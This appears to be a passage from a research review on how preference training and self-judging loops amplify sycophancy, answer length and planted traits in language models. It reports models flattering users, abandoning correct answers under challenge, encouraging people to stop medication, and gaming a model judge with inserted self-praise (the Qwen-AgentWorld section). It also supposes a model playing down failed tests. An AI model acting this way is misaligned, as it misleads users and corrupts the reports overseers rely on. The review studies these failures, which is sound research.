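*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human preferences, had GPT-4 describe them using 23 features, and predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. That is a small preference, but 2 points were enough in the example above.

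The researchers also tested 266 misconceptions on people and on Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements. The reward model preferred a sycophantic answer to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to a sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

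This was a severe test, because each sycophantic answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure may also be partly due to the detail in the sycophantic answers, since the bare corrections gave no detail.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their errors. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a different model, the chosen answers repeated users' errors less often. This is consistent with the formula, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend on the answers the starting model tends to write.

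Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The study used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers, so this result was fairly likely, although a different model had written the answers used for sorting. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor across all the prompts combined.

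A judge that learned from AI labels may favour agreement less than one that learned from human labels. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) examined Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on preferences from a language model. Reinforcement learning against it raised sycophancy only slightly, and the reward model did not favour sycophantic feedback. One suggested explanation is that the preferences carried no direct human bias, but the language model that supplied them was itself prone to sycophancy. In Liu and colleagues' run, a Starling reward model, possibly a different version, made answers much longer. A judge can apparently make answers much longer without making them much more flattering, so growth in one bias is weak evidence about growth in the other.

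### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the training pairs contain no flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose training stages are public. The researchers asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time after it.

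In about half of the DPO pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the winning answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the losing one. The larger model gives way to challenges from users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, and swapping the winners and losers reduced this to 0.6%. Yet only 4% of the full dataset was multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found no example of the model wrongly giving way to a user.

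Blank and colleagues explain this through DPO's implicit reward. If one model writes every winner and another every loser, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. Training therefore moves the policy towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second, including habits that aren't visible in any single pair. They approximate this for sycophancy by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the models that wrote the winners and losers, respectively, give way. Across 15 further DPO runs, this number accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave way.

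Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the gap in sycophancy partly reflects a gap in ability, which weakens the evidence from the correlation. But the contrast between winning and losing answers does seem to matter. Imitating only the winning answers produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, while six other methods that train on both winning and losing answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

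The problem is also hard to remove by cleaning the data. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used the same kind of test on OLMo 3 and had a language model look for sycophancy in the winning and losing answers, but also found almost no sycophantic signal. Developers who inspect the pairs in a self-rewarding loop could likewise miss a change that only a test of the trained policy would reveal.

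Other training stages can contribute more to sycophancy than preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy in three open model families and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, generally caused the largest increase. On a test of whether models echo users' opinions, DPO raised Tülu 3's sycophancy score by 7.2 points, while APO, a related method, left SmolLM3's unchanged. However, in Blank and colleagues' test of whether models abandon correct answers, the official Tülu 3 model gave way slightly less often after DPO. The same round of training may therefore make a model more likely to echo opinions but less likely to abandon correct answers.

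### What a self-judging loop might change

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the same policy writes both the preferred and the rejected answer, which removes the difference between authors that Blank and colleagues studied. The judge's selection could still create a similar difference. If the judge prefers answers that read like a more capable model's, training might also teach the policy habits that tend to accompany such writing. None of these studies tested this. Chen and colleagues' loop also mixes in preference pairs from an outside collection, so it could retain some differences between authors.

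Researchers also don't know whether a policy that becomes more sycophantic also becomes a more sycophantic judge. The judge reads the user's mistaken claim, but the user isn't challenging the judge, so a habit of giving in to users may not affect its scores. Researchers could test this by having the judge from every round score the same agreeing and correcting answers, as Shapira and colleagues did with reward models. If later judges favoured the agreeing answers by a wider margin, that would show that the judge was becoming more sycophantic too.

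### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

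Changing a signal's weight can reverse the direction of training even if the signal stays the same. Suppose the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.10 and user ratings raise it by 0.15. Flattery then lowers the combined score by 0.05 if ratings make up 20% of the total, but raises it by 0.025 if they make up 50%. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's accounts include no weights and no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

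Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias, since users such as ChatGPT's rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may share a misconception in the prompt.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no serious problem, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Like the new reward, this test relied on users' approval, so it could miss much the same problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

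The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

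The GPT-4o episode shows how approval ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, but it did not involve a model training on its own judgements. It also doesn't show whether flattery grew from one update to the next, because OpenAI's accounts give no sycophancy scores for the several personality updates it had released since May 2024.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained partly on its own judgements. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the reward for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results mostly came from tests or known answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers in pairs and ranked them, and the reward came from those rankings.

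The developers first used a mixture of public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the judge, which they call the critic, on the policy's latest attempts at the checkable tasks. They wanted the critic to apply what it learned from objective results to subjective judgments, and to keep up with changes in the policy. This gives K2 an outside check that Yuan and colleagues' loop lacks. But a program's test results don't show whether a compliment is deserved, so this check may do little to reduce flattery.

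Written rules address flattery more directly. The critic uses a set of core criteria, a set of rules against reward hacking and further criteria that human annotators wrote for particular tasks. One core criterion marks down unwarranted praise of the user. Another favours concise answers. The rules against reward hacking include these two:

- An answer must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!"
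- An answer must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request.

The critic's own biases could still affect its judgments, because K2 can weigh many of the rules against what the report calls its "internal priors". The training objective also penalises departure only from the previous policy, so small shifts could add up over many updates. The developers mixed in hand-selected examples throughout reinforcement learning to limit forgetting, which may also have limited drift. They also penalised answers that exceeded a token budget set for each type of task.

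K2's developers acknowledge that these rules may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. They say the rules penalise disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong", and that the preference for a single clear answer can discourage cautious ones. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* raises a similar concern, that suppressing one trait can encourage another, but K2's developers describe the overconfidence as a potential side effect and give no measurements.

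The report also doesn't describe how the critic's biases changed during training, and its evaluations don't test for sycophancy. K2 ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard after more than 3,000 blind user votes. That is good evidence that people liked its answers, but users also seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Praise aimed at the judge

A policy can also praise its own work to raise its score. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) saw this while training a model to simulate computer environments. The model had to predict what the computer would return after an agent's action, such as a terminal command. A language model scored each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, for a total of 5 to 25 points.

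The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation more accurate. K2's rule against self-justification targets the same kind of behaviour.

The Qwen Team used three safeguards:

- A program checked some predictions and gave them either 0 or 25 points, which self-praise could not influence.
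- The judge's instructions separated output that should match exactly from output that could vary, so that self-praise in the exact parts earned nothing.
- The system removed the policy's reasoning and passed only the marked prediction to the judge.

The combined reward gave the judge nine times the weight of the program. If those weights apply within a single prediction's reward, the program's check is worth at most 2.5 points, while self-praise that raises each of the judge's five scores by one point out of five is worth 4.5. The check alone might therefore not stop self-praise, so the other two safeguards matter. The Qwen Team doesn't report how often the policy praised itself or how much each safeguard helped. It also doesn't identify the judge as a copy of the policy, so the case shows reward hacking against a model judge, which could also happen in a self-rewarding loop.

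## Experiments that plant a trait, and the question of values

Long answers and flattery arise in ordinary training, so their causes are hard to separate. Roe and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models traits on purpose and tracking those traits through repeated training. They planted seven: a mystical, effusive tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment. To plant misalignment, they used examples of risky financial advice.

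For each trait, the researchers trained an initial model, the *seed model*, on a small set of examples. In each later cycle, they trained a model on text written by the previous model. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The evaluator and the questions stayed the same, so a rising score reflects a change in the answers. Most of the misalignment questions had nothing to do with investing (one was about what to do with a wallet found on the ground), so they also tested whether the trait had spread beyond finance.

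### Copying the last model

In two of the three training methods, the model only learned to imitate its predecessor's text. In supervised fine-tuning, a chat model learned from its predecessor's answers to requests for everyday advice. In document training, a stand-in for pretraining on web text, a model learned from documents its predecessor had written from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Each cycle normally restarted from the initial model, so the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the text.

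The traits mostly held steady or faded. In document training, which covered three traits and four models, a trait passed the 15-point threshold for amplification in 12 of 270 trials (five for bliss, five for Nvidia and two for misalignment). Amplification depended on the amount of data. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bliss and misalignment grew when each cycle used 30 documents but not when it used 50. Supervised fine-tuning was just as sensitive to the amount of data. Luck grew in some runs when planted with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when planted with 26. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle.

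Roe and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the seed model and changed only the random choices in later cycles, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the seed model as well, it grew in only 1 of 170.

Growth may be more common than the result with retrained seed models suggests. Increasing the number of hopelessness examples from 14 to 16 moved the seed model from just past the 5% mark on the trait scale to the 40% mark. Because the threshold was so sharp, a retrained seed model often lacked the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, compared with 5 of 40 for sycophancy and none of 20 for luck.

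### Preferring the newest model

Growth was far more reliable with DPO. To plant a trait, Roe and colleagues used the seed examples as winners and the initial model's answers as losers. In each later cycle, the latest model's answer always won against the initial model's. Training continued from the latest model, which also served as the reference. This setup represents users who consistently prefer the newest version of a product. No judge compared the answers, so the model never judged its own answers.

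The DPO runs used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and covered four traits, not including sycophancy. Luck grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, with $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4. It also grew when the losing answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely.

Restarting each cycle from the initial model removed almost all of this growth. The scores for luck and misanthropy did not rise significantly in the standard restarted runs. The luck score rose in a more aggressive setting, with 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, but it stopped rising after the second cycle.

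The formula for an ideal round suggests that this protection depends on keeping rounds short. As in Blank and colleagues' analysis, the reward that best fits such labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. With $\pi_0$ for the initial model and $\pi_t$ for the latest one, an ideal round therefore gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that is the same for all answers}$$

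In the ideal case, the trait compounds whether the reference is the latest model or the initial one. If the reference is the latest model, the total shift in log-odds is multiplied by $1+1/\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference is the initial model, the shift is multiplied by $1/\beta$, which is 10.

The real rounds fell far short of that ideal. Most had 160 pairs or fewer, and the model saw each pair once, so each round changed the model only slightly. These changes add up when each round continues from the last, but not when every round restarts from the same model. That probably explains why restarting worked, and a developer who trains longer in each round may get less protection from it.

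Continuing from the last model does not amplify a trait by itself. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they ran document training without restarts. *Break Step* (2026) includes a similar comparison with a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on its own text. After three generations, continued and restarted training gave matching phrase variety and perplexity. In the DPO runs, every round also pushed the model in the same direction, away from the initial model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that using the latest model as the reference can also carry faulty preferences into the next round.

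Self-rewarding training reinforces a trait in this way only if the judge prefers answers that show it. The DPO runs show what a constant preference can do, but not whether a model judging its own answers would have one.

### The cost in coherence

When a trait grew, the text usually got worse. Under supervised fine-tuning, the luckiest model reached nearly the maximum score by writing little except emojis. A misaligned model trained on documents produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since a useless model is unlikely to pass its traits on.

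The deterrent was weaker under DPO. Coherence scores fell less, although in a representative run the average sentence had become very short by the fourth cycle. The researchers also estimated the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. This rose along with luck, so the model was not just repeating a stock phrase. The branching factor dropped sharply in only three runs, all with a low $\beta$ and at least 120 pairs per cycle, and those runs also lost much of their coherence.

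Sycophancy can also grow without making the text obviously worse. In the fine-tuning runs where it grew, the models relied on formulaic praise but stayed fluent. They encouraged users who planned to stop taking medication or to run up debt on all their credit cards.

A self-judging loop might weaken the deterrent further. Nobody filtered out incoherent answers in these experiments, but even a mediocre judge would probably reject a string of emojis. The model would then train on the fluent answers that showed the trait. This is a guess, since Roe and colleagues did not test it.

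### Loops in which the users change

A model's biases can also affect who uses it. If it serves one group better, that group may send more prompts, which then shape the next model's training data. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by reducing one group's share of the prompts in each generation. Each new model learned from its predecessor's answers, in most runs by imitating them.

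They measured two biases, which moved in opposite directions:

- *Preference bias* is a model's inclination towards the content of the favoured group. In the news experiment, models continued 1,000 articles, half from left-leaning and half from right-leaning outlets, and a classifier labelled the continuations. An unbiased model should produce about 50% right-leaning text.
- *Disparate bias* is a difference in performance between groups. In the mathematics experiment, it is the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems.

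The news experiment started with 3,000 right-leaning and 2,000 left-leaning articles. (One passage in the paper reverses these numbers, but the disadvantaged left-leaning group's reported starting share of 40% matches the numbers given here.) The left-leaning share fell from 40% to 22% over three generations. The table shows how much of Llama 3.1 8B's text the classifier labelled as right-leaning.

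| Training text | Starting point of each generation | Before the loop | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Last model | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| The model's own | Base model | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Human articles | Last model | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Human articles | Base model | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

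The runs on human articles had the same shift towards right-leaning prompts but much less growth in bias, so most of the growth came from training on the model's own text. With continued training, the log-odds rose by 0.31, then 0.22, then 0.15, so the bias was still growing after three generations, but more slowly each time. Restarting from the base model limited the bias to about 65% but did not stop it from growing.

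The departure of left-leaning users seems to have mattered less than the paper's emphasis on changing users suggests. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share reached 74.0% when the proportion of left-leaning prompts declined and 74.6% when it stayed fixed. The classifier may also have added to the trend. It was trained on human articles, so its labels may have become less reliable as the generated text got worse. In the continued run with Llama 3.1, text quality fell from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3.

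In mathematics, disparate bias shrank over the generations because the models got worse overall. For example, if accuracy fell from 60% to 45% on easy problems and from 20% to 15% on hard ones, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30, even though the model did worse on both.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran a small DPO experiment, building the preference pairs by scoring text only for quality. When they continued training from the previous generation's model, the right-leaning share stayed at 63% for two generations and ended at 61%, while quality improved. Roe and colleagues' DPO runs also continued from the previous model, but their labels always favoured the planted trait. The contrast suggests that continued preference training amplifies what the labels reward but not necessarily other biases, although the news result comes from a preliminary test of three generations.

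### Measured value preferences

Political slant in a news story might be only in the wording. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, asked models for opinions directly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained three models on sets of answers in which the share expressing one group's opinion ranged from 0% to 100%.

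Their *agreement score* compares how often a model gives each group's majority answer:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model matches the first and the second group. A score of 0.5 means the model agrees with both groups equally often. The *amplification score* is how far the model overshoots the training data. If 60% of the examples reflect the first group's opinion and the model's agreement score is 0.8, the amplification score is 0.2.

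All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions in the training data. The models received either supervised fine-tuning alone or fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The effect remained when the researchers used the full answer probabilities instead of only the most probable answer, which would exaggerate a majority by itself. The models' opinions also shifted, though less, on questions that the training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

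The training method affected amplification more than the model or the kind of group did. Amplification was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and strong when the order was reversed. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) had similarly found that different preference-training methods produce different values from the same data.

An acquired preference could be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples brought every model to equal agreement. With DPO, balanced examples left the models close to where they had started, and a strong preference disappeared only when a clear majority of the examples opposed it. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of examples.

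Two models with the same agreement score could also differ in how easily their preference could be reversed. The researchers scaled down the weight changes from the last training stage and counted how many of a model's answers switched to the opposing group's. In the shorter sequences, 59% of answers switched in models that had leaned Republican before later training turned them Democratic, compared with 1% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout. This suggests that later training can hide an earlier preference without removing it.

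The preferences even passed to other models through data that expressed no opinions. Models with opposing preferences answered questions from three datasets, including one of school mathematics, and smaller models then trained on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. Restarting is therefore a less reliable safeguard, because the text that a restarted model learns from could carry a preference that nobody can see in it.

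The study did not involve self-judging or repeated rounds, and survey answers are weak evidence of a model's values. A model that picks the typical Democratic answer about healthcare might behave no differently when it helps someone choose an insurance plan. The researchers also ran three tests of social bias, but the results did not consistently follow the models' opinions.

### Three readings of a trend

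A model's answers could become longer, more flattering or more marked by a planted trait for several reasons. The model may have acquired a stylistic habit. Its judge may now apply a different standard. Or the model may have acquired a different value, meaning here a preference that guides its behaviour in situations unlike those it trained on. More than one of these explanations could be true at once, but they require different tests.

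If a model's answers grow longer only out of habit, it should be able to shorten them on request. Suppose a trained model writes 2,500 characters by default but, when asked for three sentences, gives the same advice in three good ones. Then its long answers are probably a default it can override. A failure to comply would be harder to interpret, because training can also make a habit strong enough to override an instruction. This happened to Qian's model, which ended up writing about 75 characters when asked for 300, but that doesn't show that it valued brevity in any wider sense.

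Having the old and new judges score the same fixed set of answers would reveal whether the standard of judging has changed. A general rise in scores, like that of Meta-Rewarding's judge, is not enough to show this. The set should contain pairs of answers that are equal in quality but differ in one trait, such as length. If the original judge picks the longer answer in 55% of these pairs and the third-round judge picks it in 70%, the standard has shifted in favour of longer answers.

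The reverse comparison uses one fixed judge to score old and new answers, as in Zhou's experiments, and shows whether the policy has changed. Running both comparisons after each round would separate changes in the policy from changes in the judge.

A changed value should also appear in behaviour unlike that in the training or judging prompts. If a model's flattery had grown into a general goal of pleasing users, it might play down a failed test when reporting on its own programming work, or recommend whatever product the user already seems to want. Researchers would have to check that the model had not just become less capable, which would also make it misreport test results.

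Restarting helps to locate a trait but gives little evidence of its depth, because it removes a habit or a value if either exists only in the discarded weights. It would be more informative to restart the policy and keep the latest model as a frozen judge. If the trait came back, the judge's preferences may well have passed it on. If it did not, it had probably depended on changes that accumulated in the policy. The trait's resistance to opposing training, which Liu, Xu and colleagues measured, is better evidence of how firmly the model holds it.

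### Could a habit become something deeper?

Because the policy and the judge share weights, training that changes one could also change the other. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers some evidence that shared weights can spread a learned shortcut. When one model trained on many prompts, it learned a shortcut that earned undeserved reward more strongly when the shortcut worked on more prompts. This pattern disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The experiment concerns spread from one prompt to another, which is a much smaller step than spread from writing answers to judging them.

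The best evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from research on *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the effect largely disappeared when almost the same code was given a harmless purpose, as material for a security course. The models seem to have learned from the intention the examples implied, not just from the code.

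That paper traces the spread to a *persona subspace*, a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no such training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Narrow training can therefore strengthen a general disposition that the model already has. Rewarding flattery might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test this.

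Fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the kind of data Roe and colleagues used to plant misalignment, can have the same broad effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this fine-tuning raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers still dispute how far this spread reaches and why. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that this rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general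 loss of ability. The training data in these studies also consisted of plainly harmful examples, which imply much more about the character of whoever wrote them than a preference pair in which a slightly longer answer wins.

Experiments that plant a trait give more direct evidence on repeated training, and they mostly count against the idea that the change deepens with each round. Misalignment is the trait whose broad effects are best documented, and it barely grew under continued DPO even though every label favoured the newest model. Under imitation, most traits held steady or faded. The imitation result is less reassuring for self-rewarding training, which uses preference pairs and usually starts each round from the previous round's model.

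The policy and the judge can also have different preferences even when they share weights. In Zhou, Guo and colleagues' runs, a model's rubric judgements and its implicit reward disagreed about half the time. If two measures of preference taken from the same weights can differ that much, a change in how a model writes may not produce the same change in how it judges.

The growth in answer length is best explained as a habit. Simple penalties kept answers close to their earlier length while measured quality improved, which would be surprising if the model had come to pursue length for its own sake. But length is the easiest trait to control, because a program can count characters. Flattery can't be counted this way, so a penalty for it depends on how well a judge can recognise it. The success of length penalties is therefore weak evidence that a growing preference for agreement would be as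 shallow or as easy to remove.
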